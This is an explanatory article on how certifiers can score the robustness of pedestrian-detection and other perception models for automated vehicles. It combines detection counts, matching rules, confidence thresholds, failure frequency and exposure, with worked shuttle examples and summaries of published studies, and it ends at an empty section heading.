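# Robustness scores for safety-critical perception models: combining detection errors, failure frequency and exposure

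## What a robustness score is meant to tell a certifier

A perception model is a learned model, now usually a neural network, that uses sensor data to identify what is in the surroundings. Cars, trains and aircraft use such models to find pedestrians, signs and obstacles, but the models sometimes miss objects or report ones that are not there. A robustness score is a number meant to measure how well detection holds up across the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. Certifiers, the authorities and assessors who grant or refuse permission to operate, need a score that they can compare with a limit.

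An operator applies to run an automated shuttle, with no driver on board, that will carry passengers through a small town at 20 km/h. A camera above the windscreen feeds a pedestrian detector, and the brakes act on the detector's output. The shuttle would run on four named streets, on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., in dry weather and in rain. Engineers call such a statement of places, speeds, weather and light the operational design domain. The manufacturer reports that the detector found 90 per cent of the pedestrians in a test, and the certifier has to decide whether that is good enough to let the shuttle run there.

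### From counts to rates

Suppose the 90 per cent comes from a test on 1,000 camera images, of which 100 show a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. For each image, the detector reports either a pedestrian or none, and a human annotator has recorded the correct answer. Each image then falls into one of four cells.

| | Pedestrian in the path | No pedestrian in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 90 true positives (TP) | 18 false positives (FP) |
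| Detector reports none | 10 false negatives (FN) | 882 true negatives (TN) |

A false negative is a miss, counted per image in this test, and a false positive is a false alarm. All the usual rates are fractions calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
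| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 108 = 83.3% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 18 / 900 = 2% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 972 / 1,000 = 97.2% |

Accuracy gives the highest figure of the five measures and is the least useful here. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would be right on all 900 empty images and so have an accuracy of 90 per cent. Accuracy and the false positive rate also depend on true negatives, which are hard to count when a detector draws boxes around objects, because an image has no natural number of places where a pedestrian is absent.

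Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how often pedestrians appear in the test set, which may not match how often they appear on the street. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed a pedestrian, and recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the detector would make 9 correct reports and about 20 false alarms. Precision would drop from 83 to 31 per cent even though the detector had not changed.

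### What robustness means

A detector with a good average on one test set can also perform very differently from one condition to another. Suppose 80 of the 100 pedestrian images come from dry daylight and 20 from rain at dusk. Detector A finds 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, which is 90 per cent in each condition. Detector B finds 78 of the 80 but only 12 of the 20. Both have 90 per cent recall over the whole set. In November, when perhaps half of the pedestrians come in rain at dusk, A still finds 90 per cent of them, but B finds only about 79 per cent.

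ISO/IEC technical report 24029, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives the usual definition of robustness, the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". These circumstances are mainly changes in the input data, but they can include others, such as hardware failure. In statistical testing, the tester measures performance, changes the conditions, and measures again. The tester must then show that a set of metrics meets one or more thresholds on stated test data.

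*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedure used by Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The engineer first sets the maximum tolerable deviation for a given intensity of disturbance, then disturbs the test images (with blur like that from camera vibration, or dead pixel lines like those from a damaged sensor) and compares the model's results on the disturbed and clean images. If the difference is within the limit, the model meets its requirement. If the difference is slightly above the limit, the engineer may reduce the disturbance until the model passes, but the result then shows how much disturbance the model tolerates, not that it passes at the original intensity. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) look for the point of failure from the start. They generate synthetic bad weather at increasing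 intensity and record the lowest intensity at which the detector fails. They base their measure, the average first failure coefficient, on that intensity.

A certifier should not rely on deviation alone, because it does not show how well a detector performs. A detector that finds half of the pedestrians in every kind of weather would do well on a pure before-and-after comparison but be unfit for any street. The words "any circumstances" are also a problem, since no test can cover them all. ISO/IEC acknowledges that the inputs in a test are unlikely to be varied enough for a guarantee. It also notes that current methods each cover one aspect of robustness, so an evaluator has to read several partial indicators together.

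In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center argues instead that when a model fails on disturbed or abnormal inputs, the cause is an inadequate definition of the operational design domain and of how often each input occurs in it. Pai points to conventional airborne software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a gap in the requirements. On this view, the stated domain should include abnormal and extreme inputs, and the ordinary error probability should include errors on them.

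The difference matters for the shuttle because one of its streets runs east to west, and on clear October mornings the sun is low at the end of it. Someone who follows the ISO/IEC definition treats low sun as an atypical condition and measures the drop in recall. On Pai's view, the applicant should have listed low sun in the domain, with its share of the operating time, and a miss in low sun counts like any other miss. Pai's version is more useful for a decision because it gives one probability over a stated domain, which can be compared with a limit. It also relies heavily on whoever writes the list, since a condition that nobody thought of appears in neither the domain nor the test. Pai proposes splitting a model's total error into a part due to fragility and a remainder, but leaves the method for the fragile part to future work, so the position has not yet been tested.

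### Failure frequency and the two senses of exposure

A detector can miss a pedestrian in one image without anyone being hurt. The camera takes many images as the shuttle approaches, and the detector may find the pedestrian in the next one, in time for the shuttle to brake. Safety engineers therefore distinguish errors from failures. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true one. For a perception model, a failure is an event in which such an error leads the whole system to breach a safety requirement, such as the requirement that the shuttle stop before reaching a person in its path. Failure frequency is the expected number of failures per hour, flight or kilometre of operation.

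ISO's vocabulary defines failure rate, but only for hardware elements, which break down at some rate over time. A neural network does not wear out, and once trained, it always gives the same output for the same input. Pai explains that it can still have a probability of failure because its inputs vary. If each possible input occurs with a certain probability, the model's probability of an incorrect response is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong. Because those probabilities depend on where the vehicle drives, the same detector will have a different error probability on every route.

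This is why exposure has to enter the calculation, and the word has two senses that are easy to confuse.

Exposure can mean the amount of operation, such as hours driven or flights completed. Pai uses it this way for quantitative safety objectives, which are the upper limits that a safety assessment places on the average probability of an adverse event. Engineers usually normalise this probability by a duration or a count. In civil aviation, the limit for a minor failure condition, which causes some discomfort for passengers or slightly more work for the crew, is one in 1,000 per flight hour. Such a limit is a tolerable failure rate when a safety assessment or an authority accepts it as the highest permissible failure frequency.

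In the other sense, which ISO defines, exposure is the state of being in an operational situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with the failure under analysis. The consultancy Kugler Maag distinguishes two ways to rate it. An airbag that will not fire does no harm until there is a collision, so the assessor estimates how often collisions occur. Headlights that go out during a night drive are dangerous at once, so the assessor estimates the share of operating time spent driving at night. For the shuttle, the assessor would rate pedestrians in the path by frequency and low sun by share of time.

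A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of operation, and the expected number of failures depends on how often the relevant situation occurs. Here, an encounter is a continuous situation in which a pedestrian is present and the shuttle must respond. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian throughout one encounter in 10,000. One of the four streets passes a school and has 12 encounters an hour, so 1,000 hours of operation bring 12,000 encounters and, on average, 1.2 missed ones. Another street runs between warehouses and has one encounter every ten hours, so 1,000 hours bring 100 encounters and an average of 0.01 missed ones. The hours are the same, but the school street has 120 times as many encounters. Pai also uses both operating time and situation frequency in a worked example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. He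 assumes an average flight of four hours and an average of two such signs per flight.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

In ISO 26262, exposure means how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a failure could be hazardous. Assessors assign each hazardous event a class for exposure, severity and controllability, and the standard combines the three.

| Class | Severity of injury (S) | Exposure to the situation (E) | Controllability (C) |
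|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level can be found by adding the class numbers. A sum of 10, which requires S3, E4 and C3, gives D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management. An event rated zero on any scale receives no ASIL.

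Lindland (2025), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, a trade magazine guide for engineers, rates a forward-collision braking system for a car with a driver. Severity is S3 because people can die, and exposure is E4 because a forward collision is always possible on the most complex stretches of road. Lindland considers controllability to be C1 because the driver can easily take over once warned that the system has failed, and the result is ASIL B. C1 is doubtful for a perception error, because a detector that misses a pedestrian does not register a failure and so the driver gets no warning. The shuttle has no driver, and Lindland assigns C3 to such vehicles, which raises the level to ASIL D if severity and exposure stay the same. The manufacturer might argue that a victim hit at 20 km/h would probably survive, which would lower severity to S2 and the level to ASIL C.

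Lindland also rates exposure separately for each representative stretch of road, at the most complex time of day. Each vehicle function gets the highest level that any stretch produces, so the street with the school can set the level for the whole route.

An integrity level determines which of the standard's requirements apply, and so how rigorously engineers must develop and verify the system, but it does not specify an acceptable number of misses. Aviation has a similar scheme of assurance levels. Pai explains that its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Engineers look for development errors and correct them, and confidence in the software rests on the rigour of that process. This approach suits learned models poorly because they still make errors after careful development, and ISO/IEC describes the errors built into deep neural networks as not simple to fix. Pai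 expects that regulators will require numerical safety objectives for learned components on top of the assurance levels. He also finds that the available guidance does not explain how to derive the required value of a detector's recall, or of any other metric, from such an objective.

### Why the counts do not settle the question

Suppose the certifier will tolerate one failure in 100,000 hours on the four streets. A recall of 90 per cent can't be compared with this limit directly, because recall is not a rate per hour. Someone must first work out how often misses in single images cause a failure over a whole encounter, and the answer varies enormously. In Pai's example, the system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign when at least 6 of them contain a detection. Pai calculates that the network can miss the sign in one image out of ten while the system fails to confirm it in fewer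 than 2 taxi operations out of 10,000. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but Pai concedes that successive images from a video camera are not. If glare spoils either all 12 images or none, the table of counts could be the same, but the system would fail to confirm the sign in one encounter out of ten.

False alarms need a separate calculation because they accumulate with driving time, whether or not anyone is in the street. At ten images a second, the shuttle records 36,000 images an hour, nearly all of them without a pedestrian in its path. A false positive rate of 2 per cent therefore produces about 700 false alarms an hour. Unless the braking logic filters them out, the shuttle will keep stopping unnecessarily, which could endanger standing passengers or a cyclist close behind.

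A robustness score for certification therefore has the general form

score = f(TP, FP, TN, FN, failure frequency, exposure)

where f is the rule that combines the quantities, be it a product, a weighted sum or something more elaborate. The four counts come from tests on annotated data. Failure frequency comes from an analysis of the whole system or from its operating record, and exposure from a survey of the route. The pass mark is the value of the score at which the certifier grants or refuses permission. Each input needs a unit, images or encounters for the counts and hours or kilometres for the frequency, and whoever publishes the score has to specify which sense of exposure went into it. If the operator takes the school street out of the application, the four counts stay exactly as they were, encounters per hour fall, and the score ought to change.

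## Deciding what counts as a true or false detection

Two laboratories could run the same detector on the same recording of the shuttle's route and report different numbers of misses. Before counting, each must decide which pedestrians the detector should have found and how closely a reported position must match the true one. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out these decisions for automated driving.

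A detection test compares the perception model's list of objects with a reference list of what was really there, which human annotators usually make by drawing boxes on the recorded images. An object on both lists is a true positive, an object only on the reference list is a miss, and an object only on the model's list is a false alarm.

### Which objects the detector should find

Annotators follow a labelling policy that sets out what to include and where a box should end. Annotators for nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, are instructed to draw a box when they are "reasonably sure" of an object's shape and location. Hoss found no official statistics on the accuracy of the resulting labels.

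The scope of a test can also leave out some people. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Their system, SMIRK, brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, but its requirements cover only upright pedestrians. A test limited to those requirements would not record a miss if SMIRK failed to detect someone who had fallen in front of the car.

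The reference must also cover the area for which the detector is responsible. A pedestrian outside the camera's field of view is a miss if the test concerns the whole shuttle, but Hoss considers it unfair to count that miss when testing the software alone. If annotators label the shuttle's own camera images, they may be unable to see a pedestrian washed out by low sun. The pedestrian then gets no label, and the test records no miss on the street where the camera is weakest. A separate reference sensor, such as a drone overhead, could reveal the miss, but converting its positions to the shuttle's coordinates introduces other errors.

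Whether failing to detect a hidden pedestrian or cyclist counts as a miss depends on what the rest of the vehicle does. A perception system can keep tracking a cyclist briefly after a truck blocks the view, and radar can sometimes reach an object through the gap under the truck. If the certifier expects either ability, failing to detect the hidden cyclist is a miss. If the vehicle's software always drives as if someone may be behind a truck, the tester can reasonably leave the cyclist out of the count.

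Testers also exclude objects that are too far away to matter, which can change the result a lot. On SMIRK's verification data, the detector missed 4,255 of 202,712 pedestrians, or 2.1 per cent. Within 80 m of the car, it missed 210 of 152,186, or 0.14 per cent. The limit is reasonable, since SMIRK has to recognise a pedestrian once a collision is less than four seconds away, and at its top speed of 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in that time. Excluding people by where they stand is riskier because, in an example from Hoss, a pedestrian outside the tested area may be running towards the junction. Testers also need a rule for the edge of the area, because the annotator may place a person just inside it and the detector may place the same person just outside.

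### When a detection matches an object

A detector almost never draws exactly the same box as an annotator, so the test needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector draws one of the same size, 10 pixels to the left. Together the boxes span 50 pixels of width and share 30 of them, so the IoU is 30/50, or 0.6. With an offset of 15 pixels, the IoU is 25/55, or about 0.45.

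The Caltech pedestrian benchmark counts two boxes as a match if their IoU is above 0.5, according to the summary in *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015). The five extra pixels therefore turn one true positive into two errors, a false negative for the unmatched pedestrian and a false positive for the unmatched detection.

Borg and colleagues also use 0.5, but they define a badly placed box as a false alarm only and a miss as an image in which the detector draws no box at all. Their published counts do not seem to follow that definition. True positives and misses on the verification data add up to exactly 202,712, the number of images with a pedestrian, so the badly boxed pedestrians must also be counted as misses. Many of the false alarms are also harmless. After a second model filtered out objects unlike those in the training data, 533 false alarms remained,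 and 507 of them were for children more than 80 m away. Such children occupy so few pixels that a small error in the box greatly reduces the overlap. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for a distant child would still be appropriate.

Other tests measure the distance between the centres of the two boxes, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) do in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*. The nuScenes tracking test accepts up to 2 m. This is generous for pedestrians, because a detector could place a person who is in the lane on the pavement and still score a correct detection. The same limit can be too strict for long vehicles. Hoss describes a system that detects only the rear end of a truck. The two centres are too far apart to match, so the test records a miss and a false alarm, even though the system detected the part that the vehicle behind has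 to avoid. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) doubt that any fixed limit will give intuitive matches in all circumstances.

The tester must also decide whether one object can match several detections. If each object can match only one, a pedestrian detected twice counts as one true positive and one false alarm.

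If the detector reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, the tester can record either a true positive with the wrong class, or a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist. The nuScenes test requires the classes to match. If a shuttle brakes the same way for both, the first option better reflects what happens on the street. The second is better for a shuttle that drives less cautiously around cyclists, because the error then affects how it drives near the pedestrian.

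Timing also affects which errors are counted. The nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second, but the evaluation uses only two moments a second, so it misses any brief lapse between them. Many tests also assign each detection the time when the camera took the image, which leaves computing time out of the result. If the shuttle's computer needs 0.4 seconds per image, the shuttle travels 2.2 m at 20 km/h before the brakes can react. Hoss explains that, to include this delay, the tester has to assign each detection the time when the driving software receives it.

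### Why true negatives have no natural count

The shuttle's 1,000 test images yielded 882 true negatives only because the detector gave one yes-or-no answer per image. For detectors that draw boxes, Ceccarelli and Montecchi do not count true negatives, since any image contains infinitely many boxes that the detector should not report.

Dividing the image into windows gives a countable number of negatives, but that number is arbitrary because it depends on how far the window moves at each step. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a window of 64 by 128 pixels has 73 × 45 = 3,285 positions if it moves 8 pixels at a time, and 145 × 89 = 12,905 if it moves 4. One false alarm in an empty image then gives a false positive rate of 0.03 per cent in the first case and 0.008 per cent in the second. Researchers used to evaluate pedestrian detectors per window. *Effective Pedestrian Detection Using Center-symmetric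 Local Binary/Trinary Patterns* (2010) rejects this practice because per-window results can fail to predict per-image results. One reason is that per-window results leave out detections at the wrong position or scale.

Reducing each image to a single alert, as in the shuttle's test, restores the count but hides some errors. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of software that looks for polyps in medical video, counts frames this way. Three false alarms in one frame count as one, and a false alarm in a frame with a correctly detected polyp is not counted.

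The usual substitute for a false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of images. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* treats 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At ten images a second, that is 3,600 an hour, or 180 per kilometre at 20 km/h. Rates per hour or per kilometre are easier to compare with a safety limit, but they need a rule for grouping false alarms that belong to the same event. If the detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian for two seconds, counting by image gives 20 false alarms, although the shuttle brakes only once.

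SMIRK's limit of 0.001 false alarms per image applies only after the radar has reported an object on a collision course. Converting it to an hourly rate is impossible without knowing how often the radar reports such an object. Denominators will matter in practice because UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, asks manufacturers for at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate. This is according to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed the version put to a vote.

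### Images, tracks and encounters

A tester must also choose whether to count misses by image, by encounter or by track. A track is one object's unbroken series of positions in the reference list.

Suppose the shuttle records 20 encounters. In each, one pedestrian is visible for five seconds in total before the shuttle would reach them, which gives 50 images per encounter and 1,000 overall. In 15 encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in 8 scattered images. In four others, a parked van hides the pedestrian halfway through, so the reference list has two tracks of 25 images each, and the detector misses all of the first track and none of the second. In the last encounter, it never finds the pedestrian.

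| Unit | What counts as a miss | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | No detection in the image | 270 of 1,000 | 27% |
| Track | No detection in the whole track | 5 of 24 | 21% |
| Encounter | No detection in the whole encounter | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Encounter | No detection in time to stop | 5 of 20 | 25% |

The last row assumes that the shuttle needs 15 m to stop. When the pedestrian reappears from behind the van, 2.5 seconds remain, in which the shuttle covers about 14 m, so it cannot stop in time. This row comes closest to describing failures, but it requires the most information, since the tester has to know speeds, distances and braking performance. A manufacturer could accurately report the 5 per cent "per encounter" without revealing the four probable collisions.

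SMIRK's results support Pai's point that successive images are not independent. With the filter on, the system missed 2.0 per cent of pedestrians within 80 m, counted image by image. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. In fact 2.3 per cent did, about six times as many. One likely reason is that once the filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later image. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the results are judged against a limit of 3 per cent. With the filter on, the system meets only the 3 per cent limit.

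### The confidence threshold

A detector attaches a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, to every box, and only boxes above a chosen threshold count as detections. Suppose it gives a child a score of 0.35 and a litter bin a score of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses the child and raises no false alarm. With 0.3, it finds the child but also reports the bin. With 0.38, it misses the child and reports the bin. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the same model produces different counts at different thresholds. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, describes a curve that plots the share of objects found against false alarms per image across all thresholds.

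Borg and colleagues picked a threshold of 0.448 because it kept false alarms to 0.1 per cent of images in their development data. The rate was 0.42 per cent on the internal test data and 0.21 per cent on the verification data, so the detector alone exceeded the limit on both. The filter brought both rates well below the limit, but it also discarded real pedestrians.

| Verification data, within 80 m | True positives | False alarms | Misses |
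|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 151,976 | 330 | 210 |
| Detector with filter | 149,214 | 23 | 2,972 |

At the same threshold, the filter removed 307 false alarms and added 2,762 misses. The 23 false alarms were counted with the filter and the 210 misses without it, so reporting them together would describe a system that does not exist. A test report must also use a threshold fixed before the test, because otherwise the applicant could choose one that passes.

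Research benchmarks often avoid choosing a single threshold by averaging over many. The nuScenes tracking test averages over 40 thresholds. Pedestrian benchmarks use the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image. But a vehicle on the road runs at one threshold, and the average may be a poor guide to its performance at that threshold.

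### Error categories on CityPersons

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of pedestrians and false alarms affects such an average. It used CityPersons, a dataset of street images. The dataset's standard test counts only "reasonable" pedestrians, who are at least 50 pixels tall and 65 per cent visible. Feifel and colleagues instead used labels for individual pixels to sort every pedestrian into one of five categories.

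| Category | Which pedestrians it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible, smaller | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Hidden by objects such as cars, or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Hidden by other pedestrians | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |

The limit of 190 pixels comes from a braking calculation for a car at 30 km/h. The car needs 12 m to brake and 4 m for processing. Adding a 2 m margin and the 4 m from the rear axle to the front gives 22 m, the distance at which a person 1.7 m tall appears about 190 pixels high. (For the shuttle at 20 km/h, the same formula gives 15 m.) The limit works poorly for children, because a child 1.1 m tall reaches 190 pixels only at about 14 m. A child that tall standing 18 m ahead is therefore classed as background despite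 being within the 22 m. A child mostly hidden between parked cars is not classed as foreground at any distance.

False alarms fall into three categories. In a scale error, the box has roughly the right centre but the wrong size. In a localisation error, the box overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25 but does not match. All remaining false alarms are ghost detections, which Feifel and colleagues consider the most disruptive because they are unrelated to any pedestrian.

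The team trained each of four network designs 11 times, with different random starting values, to get 44 detectors to compare. The table gives each design's mean log-average miss rate in per cent. In the last column, only ghost detections count as false alarms.

| Network design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
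| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

BGC-HRNet-w32 ranks first in every column, but the order of the other models changes. FPN-ResNet-50 is last on the standard test and second in the foreground, while MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last when only ghosts are counted. The ranking for background pedestrians matches the standard one, which suggests that small, distant pedestrians dominate the standard test. The foreground rankings are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and each of the 348 pedestrians makes up 0.29 per cent of the total.

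Feifel and colleagues then looked for a usable threshold for each detector, defined as the one with the lowest miss rate in the foreground. Seven of the 44 detectors each missed one foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. The lowest number of ghosts at a usable threshold was 0.48 per image, from an FPN-ResNet-50 detector. At ten images a second that would be about 17,000 an hour, though many would lie outside the vehicle's path. The usable threshold also varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so a threshold that suits one trained model can't be reused for another. The team set each threshold on the same images it used to count misses, so a detector with no foreground misses in those images could still miss people in others.

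### What a test report must state

Even a familiar name for a rate does not specify how it was calculated. Borg and colleagues report a true positive rate of 96.1 per cent for the detector alone within 80 m, but they divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Dividing the same 151,976 true positives by the number of pedestrians gives a recall of 99.9 per cent. A report therefore has to include the raw counts and the rules used to obtain them. The entries for the shuttle might read as follows.

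| Choice | Possible entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Labelling policy | Every person on foot, in any posture, including people pushing bicycles |
| Reference and field of view | Separate lidar, covering the full width of the street |
| Hidden pedestrians | Count from the first image in which a third of the body is visible |
| Tested area | Roadway and 2 m of pavement on each side, up to 30 m ahead |
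| Matching rule | Centres within 0.5 m on the ground, one detection per person |
| Wrong class | A pedestrian reported as a cyclist counts as found |
| Time | All ten images a second; detections timed on arrival at the braking software |
| Misses | Per encounter; missed if there is no detection before 15 m |
| False alarms | Per hour; detections less than a second apart form one event |
| Configuration | Model version, threshold of 0.30, all filters on |

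A table like this still doesn't give enough detail to repeat a test. Hoss filled in his own checklist for one of his earlier studies and found that the published version had left out several rules. It omitted, for example, that the study analysed objects only while they were in plain view and that it applied no confidence threshold. He concludes that the documents behind each entry, such as the instructions to annotators, are part of the definition. The evaluation code is also part of it, and Feifel and colleagues have published theirs.

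## Working out failure frequency from detection errors and exposure

A test report like the shuttle's gives misses per encounter and false alarms per hour. To find out how often the shuttle will put someone in danger, an assessor also needs to know how many encounters it will have on its route and how often each kind of error leads to a failure.

### The formula and its units

Misses and false alarms cause failures in different ways, so each has its own term.

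failure frequency = (encounters per hour × misses per encounter × chance that a miss becomes a failure) + (false alarms per hour × chance that a false alarm becomes a failure)

In the first term, multiplying encounters per hour by misses per encounter gives misses per hour, and multiplying that by failures per miss gives failures per hour. The second term multiplies false alarms per hour by failures per false alarm, which also gives failures per hour, so the assessor can add the two terms. The second term has no encounter rate because false alarms accumulate with driving time, but exposure still affects the chance that a false alarm does harm.

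All the numbers in this example are invented. A shuttle on busy town streets has 20 encounters an hour. Only one miss in ten becomes a failure, because most pedestrians step back or are already clear of the shuttle's path when it arrives. One false alarm in 1,000 becomes a failure. The manufacturer offers two perception models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
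| False alarms per hour | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Failures per hour from misses | 20 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.00002 | 20 × 0.000005 × 0.1 = 0.00001 |
| Failures per hour from false alarms | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 |
| Failure frequency | 0.00003 per hour | 0.00003 per hour |

Both models come to 3 failures per 100,000 hours, though their failure rates would differ on a route with other encounter rates or chances. Two thirds of Model A's failures come from failing to detect pedestrians, while two thirds of Model B's come from braking when nobody is there.

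Both models are far better than the detector in the shuttle's first test, which raised about 700 false alarms an hour. If each false alarm had a 0.001 chance of causing a failure, false alarms alone would cause one roughly every hour and a half.

The assessor has to estimate the chance that a miss becomes a failure using the same definition of a miss as the tester. If the tester counts only pedestrians the detector never found, the formula leaves out those it found too late for the vehicle to stop, however carefully the assessor estimates the chance.

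An assessor who cannot estimate a chance can set it to 1, which is safe but can distort the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about automatic emergency braking from ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards caused by inadequate design or sensing rather than by a breakdown. A false alarm makes the car brake without cause, which can lead to a collision from behind or make occupants fall. The example requires that such braking be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. It therefore treats every unintended braking as a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this is conservative, and that conservative benchmarks take more effort to meet. In the town example, a chance of 1 would raise Model A's false-alarm term from 0.00001 to 0.01 per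 hour. The misses would then hardly affect the total, and Model B would look twice as dangerous as Model A.

### How traffic masks errors

On a motorway, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may come to no harm because that vehicle is pulling away. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate how often traffic conditions make such errors harmless. Their model, from Intel and Mobileye, gives the mean time between failures (MTBF), the inverse of failure frequency, and counts only collisions as failures. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a potentially dangerous situation, meaning one in which the error would cause a collision. They do this separately for misses and false alarms and add the results.

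The situation probabilities come from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways that covers 150 hours. Oboril and colleagues treat a missed detection as dangerous in situations where the vehicle ahead is braking or the car behind would reach it in less than five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
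| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All speeds | 100% | | 19.9% |

About one severe miss in five can therefore cause a collision, where a severe miss is one that could lead to severe or fatal injuries. (At one point the paper gives the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range. Its own table and its later results fit 0.199.)

For a comparison with human drivers, Oboril and colleagues use German figures for 2019, when 19,980 motorway accidents caused severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident in about 130,000 hours. They want an automated car to go at least a million hours between such accidents. Dividing the corresponding failure frequency, one in a million hours, by 0.199 gives a permissible rate of about one severe miss in 200,000 hours. The paper states a looser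 requirement of one in 100,000 hours, but at that rate the mean time between collisions would be only about 500,000 hours. At the stricter rate, masking relaxes the requirement by a factor of five, which is small compared with the gap between present detectors and the target.

An experiment in the same paper gives an idea of that distance. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a research detector for lidar data, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. It made three severe misses, spanning 17 images in total. Seventeen images in 1.4 hours is 12.1 an hour (the paper prints "per second"), which gives a collision about every 0.4 hours with the motorway probabilities. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes every missed vehicle is standing still and the car is driving at the speed limit. It also counts every image as a new situation. Counting the three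 misses as three events would give about 2.1 an hour and a collision every 2.3 hours, a rate almost six times lower.

The motorway study leaves out false alarms. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away, and Oboril and colleagues consider the effect minor compared with that of misses. This reasoning does not apply to a shuttle with standing passengers, who can fall when it brakes hard even if no vehicle is behind it.

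The multiplication is valid only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. Oboril and colleagues assume this, but dense traffic brings vehicles close together and hides them from one another, so it may well make both dangerous situations and errors more common. They acknowledge that 150 hours of HighD recordings were too few to represent German motorways, because the distribution of speeds kept changing as they added recordings. They also acknowledge that the recordings show human drivers, and an automated car might keep a different distance.

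A single average can also hide large differences between situations. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that moves between eight states: fast or slow, at a junction or between junctions, braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often the car changes state. The probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours is about 0.001 if the car misses one hazard in 1,000, and about 0.0001 if it misses one in 10,000. The same probability of missing a hazard does the most damage when the car is driving fast between junctions. At low speed, where only minor accidents occur in the model, it does more damage at junctions.

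The absolute figures depend on how likely an overlooked hazard is to cause an accident. Popov and colleagues say such rates might be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values instead. In the town example, the 0.1 and the 0.001 are therefore the least certain numbers in the formula. An assessor should recalculate the failure frequency with higher and lower values for them. Doubling both chances would double the result.

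### Splitting exposure from misperception

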